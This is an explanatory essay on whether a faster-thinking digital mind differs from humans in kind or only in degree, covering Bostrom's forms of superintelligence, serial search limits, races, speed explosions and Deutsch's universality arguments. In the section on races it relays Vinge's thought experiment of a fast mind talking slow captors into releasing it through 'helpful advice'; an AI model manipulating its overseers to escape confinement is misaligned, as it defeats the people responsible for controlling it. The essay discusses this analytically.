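# Speed advantage of digital minds: whether faster hypothesis generation makes a difference of kind or only of degree

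## Faster minds, more minds and better minds: the question and its terms

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) uses the term for both AI systems with general intelligence and uploads or emulations, which are hypothetical software copies of particular human brains. A computer can run the same program faster or slower, so neither kind of mind has to think at human speed. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether a much faster mind could do things that people cannot do at all or would only do the same things sooner.

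Suppose a researcher and a machine have the same knowledge and use the same methods, but the machine is five times faster. Both start work on a problem on Monday morning. They try the same ideas in the same order and reach the same answer, the machine on Monday evening and the researcher on Friday evening. On this one problem, the machine seems to differ from the researcher only in speed. It is less obvious that speed alone describes the difference after ten years, when the machine has done fifty years of thinking, more than most scientific careers contain.

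The speed-up factor, k, is how many times faster one thinker does the same mental work than another. For this machine, k is 5. Subjective time is the amount of thinking a mind gets through, measured in the time a human would need for it, so the machine gets through five years of subjective time in each calendar year. The machine need not experience anything for the term to apply. Sotala points out that even a mind 10% faster than its rivals (k = 1.1) gains more than an extra month every year, and concludes that it would outcompete any mind with equal skills and resources. That may well be right about contests, but it leaves open whether the slower mind could have reached the same results later.

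### Proposing answers and checking them

People who argue about speed mostly picture inquiry as what computer scientists call generate and test, which means proposing a candidate answer, checking it, and proposing another if it fails. A standard example is the eight queens puzzle, in which the goal is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. There are about 4.4 billion ways to put eight pieces on 64 squares. Someone who checked one arrangement per second, without sleep, would need 140 years to try them all. At k = 5 the same job would take 28 years.

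A better player would check far fewer arrangements. Two queens in the same row or column always attack each other, so every solution has exactly one queen in each row and each column. Only 40,320 arrangements meet that condition, and checking them at the original rate takes about eleven hours. Here the insight helps far more than the speed-up, and it does so by changing which candidates the player proposes. By assumption, the researcher and the machine propose the same candidates.

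Science fits the picture more loosely, since nobody has a list of all possible hypotheses, but some scientists have built machines based on it. Ross King, who developed a robot scientist named Adam, told Communications of the ACM that the idea was to "automate the cycle of scientific research", which includes forming hypotheses as well as testing them. According to a Scientific American article, Adam's makers gave it facts about yeast genes, enzymes and the reactions those enzymes catalyse. These facts form a model that software can use to make predictions, which laboratory robots can then test.

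A speed-up can apply to either half of this cycle or to both. Times Higher Education's *Robot era nears as machine conducts 100,000 experiments a year* describes an example of each. The machine in the headline speeds up testing. In a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency programme, a computer reads tens of thousands of papers and puts together a hypothesis, which humans then test at the pace laboratory work allows.

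The time saved depends on which part of the research gets faster. If one round takes a day of thinking and four days at the bench, making the thinking five times faster cuts the round from 5 days to 4.2. Making the bench work five times faster cuts it to 1.8 days, and making both five times faster cuts it to one. So "five times faster" is incomplete without the task it applies to. In the example of the researcher and the machine, it applies to mental work, and an answer by Monday evening is possible only if the problem needs nothing else.

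### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The usual terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) separates three ways an intellect could greatly outperform the best human minds. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, illustrates them with a baker, who can be better by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes.

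A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a brain emulation on fast hardware, and *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces the passage in which he describes it. An emulation running at 10,000 times the speed of a biological brain reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. One running at a million times the speed of a biological brain does a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. Events outside the computer still happen at their usual speed, so to the 10,000-fold mind a falling teacup seems to take hours to reach the carpet (about an hour and a quarter for a drop of one metre). By "much faster" Bostrom means several orders of magnitude. The machine with k = 5 therefore falls well short of a speed superintelligence, and a claim about minds at 10,000 times human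 speed may not hold for that machine.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system across many general domains. Firms and academic fields are modest versions of this. Bostrom's example of one large enough to qualify is a planet with today's communications technology and a million times Earth's population. If one person in ten billion is as gifted as Newton or Einstein, 700,000 such people would be alive there.

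Quality superintelligence is the hardest of the three to define. Bostrom describes it as a system at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in a qualitative sense. He concedes that the notion is unclear, because nobody has met a mind much above the top of the human range, so he illustrates it with minds that lack some human ability. Elephants and whales probably have brains with more raw computing power than human brains, yet they have no complex structured language and very limited abstract reasoning. People with congenital amusia cannot hum or recognise a simple tune, though the rest of their thinking is normal. Both groups seem to lack some particular mental capacity, which extra speed would not supply. A quality superintelligence would have capacities that humans lack, and would compare to humans roughly as humans compare to chimpanzees. The mathematician and novelist Vernor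 Vinge drew a similar distinction two decades earlier, between "weak" superhumanity, a human-like mind running fast, and "strong" superhumanity, which is something more.

Bostrom then compares what each form could achieve directly and indirectly. A system's direct reach is what it can do itself, and its indirect reach also includes whatever it could build another system to do. Any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two, so their indirect reaches are equal. Humanity's indirect reach is the same, provided that people can eventually build some form of superintelligence.

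Indirect reach is thus too generous a standard for comparing minds, since it treats nearly everything capable of engineering as equal. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, because humans could match a superintelligence at any task by first inventing one and then giving it the task. They rule this out by limiting the humans' resources. They require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, which is not enough to build a superintelligence first. It must also finish sooner, by a factor of perhaps ten or more, so their standard combines quality with speed.

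Direct reaches are harder to rank, and Bostrom doubts they have a definite order. Other things being equal, a speed superintelligence should be best at tasks with many steps that must be done in sequence. Collectives should be best at tasks that divide into parts or need many perspectives. Bostrom thinks quality superintelligence is "in some vague sense" the most capable form.

### One after another, or all at once

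The comparison of speed with numbers depends on the difference between serial and parallel work. Baking one cake is mostly serial work, because each step needs the result of the last, as when a cake must be baked before it can be iced. Baking ten cakes is parallel work, because ten ovens can each bake one at the same time. If a cake needs an hour in the oven, ten ovens can bake ten cakes in an hour, but they cannot bake one cake in six minutes.

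Engineers describe the same contrast in terms of latency, which is how long one step or answer takes, and throughput, which is the total work done per second. Adding ovens raises throughput but leaves latency unchanged, whereas an oven that bakes five times faster improves both. Likewise, five ordinary researchers and one researcher at k = 5 have the same throughput, in theory, but very different latencies. *Superintelligence 5* applies this to looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only slightly sooner than one person would.

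Writers do not always distinguish latency from throughput. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which proposes a way to score AI systems against human abilities, gives speed a tenth of the total score. The speed portion covers abilities such as reading, writing and basic arithmetic, and the comparison with a well-educated adult may use latency or throughput. A system could apparently do well by reading a thousand documents at once, even if it took as long over each as a person would. That is probably fine for a test of office skills, but it would not show whether the system could finish a long chain of reasoning sooner than a person.

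Subjective time has the same ambiguity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) forecasts AI researchers that spend the equivalent of a million years learning an area of mathematics only five years old. A single mind could do that in five years if it ran 200,000 times faster than a human. A million copies at human speed could reach the same total in one year, if it is fair to add their separate years together. The same passage also describes AIs working on one problem for thousands of *consecutive* human lifetimes, which would require a single mind that runs either much faster than a human or for a very long time.

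Current AI systems can use extra computing power in either way. Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses while answering a question. The model can use it serially, by writing a longer chain of reasoning in which each step builds on earlier ones, or in parallel, by producing many separate answers and selecting one. Genewein and colleagues call these depth and breadth, and list both under "internal processing speed" as a single advantage of digital intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats them as separate quantities, and the paper's announcement, *New report*, lists a section on how faster thought contrasts with more thought.

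### Two meanings of "qualitative"

Much of the disagreement about speed arises because people use "qualitative" for two different claims. One is that there is a gap in practice, meaning that the faster mind regularly gets results that the slower one cannot get in the time that matters. The other is that there is a gap in principle, meaning that the better mind gets results that the other could not get with any amount of time, notes and help. This help has to exclude the better mind and any superior machine that the weaker mind might build. Otherwise the test would count indirect reach, which includes results a mind gets by building a smarter one, and any mind capable of engineering would pass.

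The researcher and the machine show how a speed-up can produce a gap in practice without a gap in principle. Let W be the size of a problem, counted in years of serial human thought by the methods the two of them share, and let T be the number of years available. The researcher solves the problem if W is no greater than T. The machine solves it if W is no greater than kT. The problems that only the machine solves are those in between:

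T < W ≤ kT

With a career of 40 years and k = 5, only the machine can solve problems that need more than 40 and up to 200 years of thought. Both can solve a problem that needs 30 years, but one that needs 1,000 years is too long for either. Deadlines can be much shorter than a career. If an epidemic leaves one year to find a treatment, and the search requires only thinking, then only the machine can succeed when the search takes between one and five years of thought. For practical purposes, the machine can then do something the researcher cannot.

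Yet the researcher could in principle solve every one of those problems by the same steps, given 200 years instead of 40 and notebooks to record what they would forget. Successors who took over the notebooks could do it too. Raising k to 10,000 makes the band much wider but doesn't change this.

That result assumes that only thinking needs to be counted and that the two minds use the same methods throughout. A mind with centuries of subjective time might change its methods. How much the gap in practice matters depends on how many problems worth solving lie in the band, and the formula can't be used to calculate that number.

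A gap in principle would look more like the one between people and chimpanzees. A chimpanzee with a longer life and a supply of paper would presumably still not arrive at algebra. Bostrom suspects that some problems are beyond humans in the same way, with parts that depend on one another so heavily that nobody can verify the steps separately, and that they may require concepts too deep for humans to find or use. He allows that a speed superintelligence might "perhaps" solve some of them.

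There are three main competing views on whether a speed advantage makes a difference of kind or only of degree. The threshold view holds that a fast enough mind can do things that slower minds cannot do at all, so a difference of degree becomes one of kind. The second view holds that speed gives only more of the same, so a faster mind reaches sooner what a slower one would reach later. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accordingly expects, in *The Singularity Is Far*, that humans could still follow a history made by such minds, though only in "extreme slow motion". The hardware view holds that enough hardware can reproduce the strength of parallel processing, including that of the human brain, so what looks like a difference between kinds of mind is a difference in resources.

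## The case that a faster mind crosses a threshold

The best-known argument for a threshold compares human thought with evolution. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, observes that animals can adapt and even invent things, but often no faster than natural selection. Natural selection can try out a change only in living animals, so "the world acts as its own simulator". People can run "what if" trials in their heads instead. Someone who has to cross a flooded river can picture three routes in a minute and reject two, while a species comes to avoid such crossings only after many generations of drownings. Vinge estimates that people can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Computers could run such trials much faster than brains, and Vinge expects that to bring a change as large as the one from animals to humans.

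The premise about speed holds up fairly well. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* compares how fast human culture and biology change. Both rates look higher when measured over short periods, which exaggerates recent change, but culture is still significantly faster after correcting for this. But culture is the joint product of many people who teach one another, and thought differs from natural selection in more than speed. If most of the human advantage came from those other differences, running human thought faster would not reproduce that advantage.

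### Speed or a better way of searching

In natural selection, every intermediate form has to survive and breed, so a lineage can't pass through ten useless designs on the way to a good one. This handicap has little to do with pace. An engineer can work through useless designs, at least on paper, and can also learn from the way each one fails, whereas selection responds only to how well an organism does overall.

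Learning theory has a precise version of that last difference. In 2009 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant published a mathematical model of evolution as a kind of learning. According to *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020), the main result is that evolution in this model can reach exactly what a learner could reach through correlational statistical queries, which measure only how well a candidate agrees with the right answer on average. *Evolution and Computational Learning Theory* (2013) adds that learning from statistical queries is weaker than learning from individual examples.

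A learner that sees only average scores can be much weaker than one that sees individual cases. Suppose a lamp is wired to 40 switches and lights when an odd number of the switches in some hidden set are up. The task is to find the set, and there are about 1.1 trillion possible sets. Any wrong guess predicts the lamp correctly exactly half the time, however close it is to the right set, so a learner that sees only average scores can't tell which guesses are closer and may have to try nearly all of them. A learner that sees individual cases can treat each one as an equation, and about fifty random cases are almost always enough to solve for the set. The first learner would have to run billions of times faster to keep up. This is still only a practical gap, because the list of sets is finite, but a mind with k = 5 would close very little of it.

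In *Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) reads Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up with the processors doing the thinking, and gives two objections. First, progress accelerated greatly over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, while brains ran at the same speed. Second, computers became vastly faster during the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress. The first objection shows that something other than speed, presumably the sharing and storing of knowledge, can produce an enormous acceleration, though it doesn't show that speed is useless. The second is weaker, since the computers of 1998 did calculations for researchers, but people still did the research.

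Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, considers whether such gains can happen only once. If humans outdid chimpanzees mainly by becoming able to accumulate knowledge, they can't gain that ability a second time. Yudkowsky accepts that our ancestors crossed such thresholds but is "extremely skeptical" that none remain. He lists error-free reasoning through a very long series of steps among the abilities people still lack. A fast mind might come closer to that, although avoiding errors depends on accuracy as well as speed.

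The comparison with evolution gives the threshold view some support, but less than Vinge draws from it. It involves a speed-up in the thousands, together with a better method of search. Vinge was also writing about minds more intelligent than humans, and he doubted that running a dog's mind faster would give it human insight. The comparison therefore provides almost no evidence about a machine that thinks exactly like a researcher, but five times faster. The case that such a machine crosses a threshold has to rest on what a person can do with more thinking in the same number of years.

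### Problems longer than a lifetime

A person with a 40-year career can't finish a problem that takes 60 years of continuous thought, but a mind that thinks five times as fast (k = 5) can finish it in 12 years. Even k = 1.5 would be enough to fit the work into 40 years.

Yudkowsky points out that people today do things that would have looked like magic in the eleventh century, because nobody then had imagined them. He argues that most of what separates the two periods is a series of discoveries that had to come one after another, a property he calls "serial causal depth". Nobody could have invented jet planes at the same time as internal combustion engines. If thinking were the only thing that took time, a civilisation running at k = 5 would make the same thousand years of progress in 200 years, and one running at k = 100 would make it in ten. However, this example requires the whole civilisation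 to speed up, not just one of its members.

People can pass their work on, but each successor has to catch up first, and in some cases that could take a whole career. Suppose, for illustration, that a working life lasts 40 years and that mastering every four years of earlier work takes one year. The first researcher puts in 40 years on the problem. The second spends ten years reading and adds 30, and the third spends 17.5 years reading and adds 22.5. The total approaches 160 years but never reaches it, because a newcomer would need an entire career to master 160 years of earlier work. For minds that also work for 40 calendar years but think five times as fast (k = 5), the ceiling is 800 years. A chain of human researchers could therefore never finish a problem that needs 500 years of thought, while the fourth mind in a chain of fast ones would finish it.

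This gap comes from the length of a career and the quality of the notes, so it isn't a gap in principle. A researcher who lived long enough, or successors with a better textbook, could get further. Fields regularly make their knowledge easier to learn. For example, students now learn in a year or two the calculus that took mathematicians generations to work out. Specialists also divide a subject so that nobody has to master all of it, which helps unless the problem requires one person to understand everything.

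A digital mind that didn't age could solve the 60-year problem at ordinary human speed by working on it for 60 years, which further complicates the threshold view. Whether a single mind can solve the problem depends on how much thinking it can do before it stops, and speed is one way to increase that amount. Speed matters in its own right when somebody needs the answer sooner.

### Races

Often somebody needs a result sooner because a rival is working on the same problem. The first to reach it may get the patent, the market or the credit, and the second may get nothing. A mind that is only modestly faster can therefore win far more often than its rivals.

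The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of any real contest. Assume that each step in a project takes a random, exponentially distributed time. This means that the chance of finishing in the next hour is always the same, however long the work has already gone on, as it might be for someone waiting for the right idea. Assume also that the two rivals' luck is independent. At any moment the faster mind is k times as likely as the slower one to finish its current step, so its chance of winning a one-step race is

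k / (k + 1) = 5/6 ≈ 83%

for k = 5. In a ten-step race, each newly completed step belongs to the faster mind with the same probability, 5/6. By the time the two have completed 19 steps between them, one of them must have reached ten. The faster mind therefore wins if it completes at least 10 of those 19 steps:

P(win) = sum, for j from 10 to 19, of C(19, j) × (5/6)^j × (1/6)^(19 − j) ≈ 99.96%

Here C(19, j) is the number of ways to choose j steps out of 19. The slower mind, which won one in six single-step races, now wins about one in 2,800. Its chances fall because luck averages out over many steps, but the difference in speed remains.

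| Speed-up factor | One step | Ten steps | A hundred steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1.1 | 52% | 58% | 75% |
| k = 2 | 67% | 94% | over 99.99% |
| k = 5 | 83% | 99.96% | over 99.99% |

Sotala claims that a mind 10% faster outcompetes any mind with equal skills and resources, but the top row shows that this depends on luck and the length of the race. With luck of this kind, the faster mind wins a ten-step race not much more than half the time, and it needs about a thousand steps to win 98% of the time. Less luck would help the faster mind. If each step is equally hard for both rivals, as in the example of the researcher and the machine, the faster mind wins every time, however small its speed advantage.

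Direct contests can have much sharper thresholds. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay on how quickly language models could run, gives the example of a robot with a high-speed camera playing rock-paper-scissors against a person. A robot that is slightly too slow has to guess and wins about a third of the games, but one fast enough to see the shape the person's hand is forming can pick the winning shape and may win every time. The essay also notes that in high-frequency trading, a trader who is faster by a nanosecond may win most of the trades. Speed makes a new strategy possible here, and the speed required depends on the opponent.

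Vinge's example of a contest uses a far larger factor. He supposes that you are confined to a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than you do. He has little doubt that within a few years of your time you could think of "helpful advice" that would lead them to let you out. Three years of your planning would be about 95 seconds to them.

None of these victories shows that the loser could not have found the same answer or made the same move with more time. A person could use the same trick against the robot if its hand moved slowly enough. But where only the winner gets the result, only the practical gap matters, and being several times faster is enough if the race is long.

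### When learning speeds up learning

Sotala's argument about small advantages is partly simple addition. After a decade, a mind with k = 1.1 is one year of thinking ahead of its rival, but it has still done only 10% more thinking. The lead grows faster than that only if what the mind learns early makes its later learning more productive, as a researcher who learns statistics in the first year may get more out of every later experiment.

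Suppose a researcher's output per hour of thought doubles with every ten years of thinking. After 40 calendar years it has doubled four times, to 16 times its starting level. A mind with k = 5 has done 200 years of thinking by then, so its output per hour has doubled 20 times, to about a million times the starting level. Thinking five times as fast has made each hour of its thought more than 65,000 times as productive as the researcher's. With k = 1.1, the faster mind's output per hour would be only about a third higher than the researcher's.

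Those numbers depend entirely on steady doubling, which human learning seldom sustains for long. People who practise a skill usually improve quickly at first and slowly later. If output per hour grew with the square root of thinking time, five times as much thinking would make it only 2.2 times as high. Yudkowsky describes a worse possibility, in which each equal gain in performance needs exponentially more computing power because the easy improvements run out. He doubts it because the step from Homo erectus to Homo sapiens did not take ten times as long as the step from Australopithecus to Homo erectus. The paper calls this version of the comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and the comparison is about how quickly evolution improved brains, not how quickly one brain learns.

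Even with steady doubling, the researcher would reach the millionfold level after 200 years. Compounding greatly raises the stakes for the problems that only the faster mind can solve in time, but these are still the problems that take between T and kT years of thought.

More interestingly, the faster mind might use its extra years to find a better way of thinking, for example by being the first to notice that the lamp problem can be written as equations. If the slower mind could learn the same method from a book, it would lose this disadvantage once the book was published. Sotala also describes a change that no book could pass on. A digital mind with access to its own program might improve its pattern recognition, notice inefficiencies it had missed, and use the processing time it saves to look for more. A mind that had rewritten itself in this way might well end up beyond human reach in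 principle. But it would get there by changing its own program, which a slower mind with the same access might also do, only later. Speed alone would not take a faster copy of a researcher that far if it lacked this ability.

### The speed explosion

In the most ambitious version of the argument, fast minds design the computers that they themselves run on. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls the result a "speed explosion" and quotes a short version that Yudkowsky published in 1996. Computing speed doubles every two years while humans do the research. Once AI systems of human ability take over, it doubles every two *subjective* years. The first doubling takes them two calendar years. They then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third six months:

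2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

After ten doublings, the systems run 1,024 times faster than at the start, and only about a day and a half of the four years remains. In theory, infinitely many more doublings fit into that time. The process needs no initial speed advantage, since it starts from k = 1. Starting at k = 5 would shorten the four years to less than ten months.

The arithmetic is right, but it rests on strong assumptions. Hanson (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, a mailing-list reply to Yudkowsky, objected that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that nobody had shown why a doubling should keep taking two subjective years. The second objection matters more, because the result depends on how much work each doubling takes. If every doubling needs 50% more work than the one before, the series becomes 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + ... and adds up to eight years, which is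 still an explosion. If every doubling needs twice the work, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, and doublings keep arriving every two years. If every doubling needs more than twice the work, they slow down.

The series also leaves out everything that takes calendar time, such as building the chips. Adding six months of construction to each doubling removes the infinity, since speed could then never double more than twice a year. Ten doublings would still take only about nine years. The new hardware also has to make each mind think faster, not just let more minds run at once. Yudkowsky notes that the serial speed of processors had hardly improved between 2004 and 2013. Partly for such reasons, he drops his teenage view in the 2013 paper and no longer expects faster hardware to be a key factor. He expects better algorithms to matter more, and AI systems to spread onto existing machines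 instead of waiting for new factories.

Chalmers traces the speed explosion to Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, but the equations there describe something different. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, let c stand for the size of the computer science community, counting artificial members, and x for the computing power a dollar buys. With R for the rate of spending on AI and A for a constant,

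dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, money buys artificial researchers, and buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper faster when there are more researchers. Solomonoff set A so that the original human community would double x every four years. For any positive R, c then becomes infinite in a finite time, which is about 11 years if the first year's spending buys capacity equal to a tenth of the original community. No individual researcher in the equations thinks faster, so the feedback raises throughput but not necessarily the speed of any single line of thought. Solomonoff warned that infinities like this usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, but he still thought hundredfold growth within those 11 years was very likely.

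Physics rules out infinite speed, as Chalmers accepts, but human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits on processing speed. A feedback loop that stopped well short of infinity could still make minds thousands of times faster than humans, which is the range in Vinge's comparison with evolution. That would be a vast gap in practice, but a gap in principle could come only from greater intelligence, and Chalmers does not count extra speed by itself as extra intelligence. He treats a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion as logically independent, though the two work best together. In his combined example, each generation of machines is twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent, so ten generations multiply speed by 1,024 and intelligence, if it can be measured on such a scale, by about 2.6.

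## The case that speed gives only more of the same

Vinge separated speed from intelligence well before Chalmers did, in the same essay that compares thought with evolution. Weak superhumanity, in his terms, is only faster thinking. He expects strong superhumanity to be profoundly different, though he finds it hard to say what it would be like. He imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

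Running a dog's mind faster would presumably not give it human insight. A dog that thought a hundred times faster would decide sooner whether to chase a squirrel, but it would still have no language to record what it learned and no concept of proof. Vinge adds that the result might be different if the dog's mind were "cleverly rewired" before being run fast. The rewiring would supply the missing ability, and the speed would multiply what the dog could do with it.

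### What the fast dog lacks

The example of the sped-up dog can be reconciled with Vinge's comparison with evolution, in which faster "what if" trials bring a change as great as the arrival of humans. The comparison is mostly about how quickly the world would change, whereas the dog example is about what one mind could understand. Minds that think like people, only much faster, could transform the world within a few years without having a thought that is beyond a human, so the gap between them and humans would exist in practice but not in principle. The comparison also starts from minds that can already run such trials, and a dog has little of that ability to speed up.

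The dog example shows that speed can't repair a missing ability, but not that speed adds little to a mind that can already do science. Human brains have hardly changed in the last thousand years, yet in that time people have worked out calculus, the germ theory of disease and quantum mechanics. Many people did that work, and a single fast mind would have no colleagues, but human thinking can clearly keep producing new insights for a very long time.

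The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that our distant ancestors could already create knowledge, since they made clothes and campfires. Yet they went through hundreds of thousands of years of near stasis, which he blames on cultures that suppressed new ideas. He accepts that larger populations speed up progress, but thinks population has never been the biggest factor, and gives ancient Athens as an example. His account of prehistory is speculative, but if it is even roughly right, a mind can have the ability to innovate and barely use it. Running such a mind five times faster would still produce very little.

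Vinge also suspects that weak superhumanity might not last. He guesses that a fast mind confined by slow captors would burn out in a few weeks of outside time, and says that any mind of fixed capacity would look like "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. At a million times human speed, three weeks contain more than 57,000 years of subjective time, so this could limit very fast minds. But he offers no evidence for it, and a mind running at five times human speed (k = 5) would take 600 calendar years to live through 3,000 subjective ones.

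### Universal computers

A person differs in kind from a dog, but Deutsch argues that nothing could differ in kind from a person. He starts from the premise that all thinking is a form of computation. Any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate any other, given enough time and memory, and Deutsch counts human brains among these universal computers. He concludes that they "can think anything that AGIs can". An AGI (artificial general intelligence), a machine that creates new explanations as people do, could therefore differ from a human brain only in speed and memory.

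A patient person with paper, a pencil and a processor's manual could emulate a computer by working through any program's steps by hand, and would get the same answer as the machine. At one operation per second, the person would need about 32 years to reproduce what a processor that performs a billion operations per second does in one second.

Aaronson's 2008 post *The Singularity Is Far* uses the theory of computation to make a similar point. Some machines do differ in kind. A finite automaton, whose only memory is a fixed number of internal states, can tell whether a line of brackets contains an even number of them, but not whether they all pair up correctly if they may be nested to any depth. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do this because it has an unlimited tape to write on. Aaronson says that no machines are as far beyond Turing machines as Turing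 machines are beyond finite automata. Above a certain threshold, every machine can simulate every other, and they differ only in how long they take. He therefore doubts that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. Following a mind ten thousand times faster than ours in what he calls "extreme slow motion" would mean spending about 27 years on each day of its reasoning.

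In the same post Aaronson guessed that human-level AI was probably many centuries or millennia away. In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), he wrote that he was wrong not to take more seriously the prospect of a transformation within a decade. The point about computation doesn't depend on the date, but he has also come to describe superintelligence differently. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022), an exchange with the psychologist, he imagines something that exceeds the mathematician John von Neumann by as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person, in understanding and insight rather than "mere memory or calculation speed". He sees little reason to think that human brains are close to the physical limit, since the birth canal restricts their size and they did not evolve to do algebraic number theory.

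These two views are compatible, because following a thought is different from finding it. An average person with enough time might be able to check von Neumann's proofs line by line and still never have come up with them. Deutsch makes a related point in Walker's podcast conversation *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, where he says that a universal machine can run any program but has almost no knowledge built in, and that the real problem is to create the knowledge needed to write the program. So a brain that could run a certain line of thought might never arrive at it. Someone with unlimited time could write out every possible text in order, eventually including every theory that fits into words, but would still have to recognise the right one.

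Deutsch bridges this gap with the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that all new knowledge comes from guessing explanations and criticising the guesses. If so, any mind that can guess and criticise creates knowledge in fundamentally the same way as any other. On this view, people are universal explainers as well as universal computers, and can in principle explain anything that has an explanation. The part of the argument about computation rests on well-established mathematics, but the part about explanation is a philosophical thesis that many people who accept the mathematics reject.

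Even if both halves are right, they rule out only a gap in principle. Deutsch sets speed and memory aside, but speed is the only difference between the two minds being compared. The machine with k = 5 can still finish a problem that takes 200 years of thought, which the researcher can't do in a 40-year career. Deutsch accepts that such limits exist. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, and says there are many cases we couldn't solve within the age of the universe.

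His answer is that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to think just as fast. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, doubts that anyone can expand the speed and memory of a human brain so easily. Patel seems right for now, because a digital mind needs only a faster computer to speed up, while nobody knows how to make a living brain run five times faster. Writing and calculators speed up parts of human thinking, but a digital mind can use them too. In practice, the gap would last at least until people had the technology to close it, which might come too late to help them in a race.

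### Ideas that might be closed to people

The astrophysicist Martin Rees holds the opposing view. He suggests that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes Deutsch's reply from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch argues that if our brains lack only speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If our brains lack something that no automation could supply, then Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch considers equivalent to an appeal to the supernatural.

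I don't think the second half of this reply works as it stands. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, and nobody concludes that it is supernatural. Deutsch would answer that people, unlike chimpanzees, are universal explainers, but that is the point in dispute.

Some participants in the discussion object that a truly universal machine has infinite memory and accepts any program, whereas a person has finite memory and can't wipe and reload their brain. Some of the brain's structure may be permanent, such as the innate basis for language that the linguist Noam Chomsky proposed, and this could restrict which concepts a person can form. Another participant replies that people can create more memory whenever they need it. Extra memory helps when a person can take in an idea piece by piece, but it may not help when the pieces make sense only together, which Bostrom suspects is true of some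 problems.

Another objection is that computing something is not the same as understanding it. Given an infinite notebook and infinite time, one participant could probably compute a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, but says this would have little to do with understanding the result. Similarly, if an immortal dog could learn to move tokens according to a short list of rules, it could in theory carry out any computation, including all of integral calculus. Few people would say that the dog then understood calculus. Also, no human could give an example of an idea that no human can think of, so the lack of known examples tells us very little.

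In the interview with Patel, Deutsch supposes that one part of the brain produces mathematical insight and that somebody is born without it. He argues that this part can only be a kind of computer, connected to the rest of the brain by electrical and chemical signals. An artificial device that sent the same signals would do the same job, so the person could still have the insight.

This may be true, but it changes the question. The person has acquired the missing ability by becoming a different and better mind. The example therefore shows that people could reach the insight indirectly, just as humanity can reach whatever a superintelligence can by building one, but not that the original mind could have reached it. A participant in the online discussion makes much the same point. He says a version of himself with an expanded brain might come to understand anything but couldn't necessarily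 explain it to his present self, any more than he could now explain to himself as a small child what group theory implies for semiconductors.

Speed alone can't give a mind ideas that are permanently closed to people, whether Deutsch or Rees is right. No mind can have such ideas if Deutsch is right, and if they do exist, as Rees holds, a mind that thinks exactly like a person will miss them at any speed.

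### How much further a faster search gets

Speed may also add less than it seems to, even in practice. Deutsch describes the pursuit of understanding as a search through a space of ideas "far too large to be searched exhaustively", and Pinker makes the same point about the space of possible solutions to a problem. In such searches, the number of candidates often grows exponentially with the length of the solution, and when it does, a constant speed-up helps surprisingly little.

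Suppose a solution is a chain of steps, with b options to consider at each step. There are b^d possible chains of d steps. Someone with enough time to check N chains can therefore search every chain of length

d = log N / log b

A mind that is k times faster can check kN chains in the same time, so it can search to a depth of

log(kN) / log b = log N / log b + log k / log b

The speed-up adds only the last term, log k / log b. With ten options at each step (b = 10), thinking five times faster (k = 5) adds 0.7 of a step, and thinking a thousand times faster adds three steps.

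Those figures are for a thinker who takes all ten options equally seriously. But good judgement rules out most options before checking begins. A thinker who finds only one option worth considering at most steps, and two at about one step in seven, has an effective b of about 1.1. The same speed-ups then add about 17 and 72 steps. The table shows the depth each mind can reach in the time an ordinary-speed mind needs to check a million chains.

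| Options per step | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 10 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 9.0 |
| b = 2 | 19.9 | 22.3 | 29.9 |
| b = 1.1 | 145 | 162 | 217 |

Speed helps by the same percentage in every row, about 12% at k = 5 and 50% at k = 1,000. But problems have a whole number of steps, so with b = 10, seven-step problems are too long for the mind with k = 5, just as they are for the slower one. With b = 1.1, the faster mind can solve problems up to 17 steps longer than the slower one can. The value of speed therefore depends heavily on the quality of the guesses.

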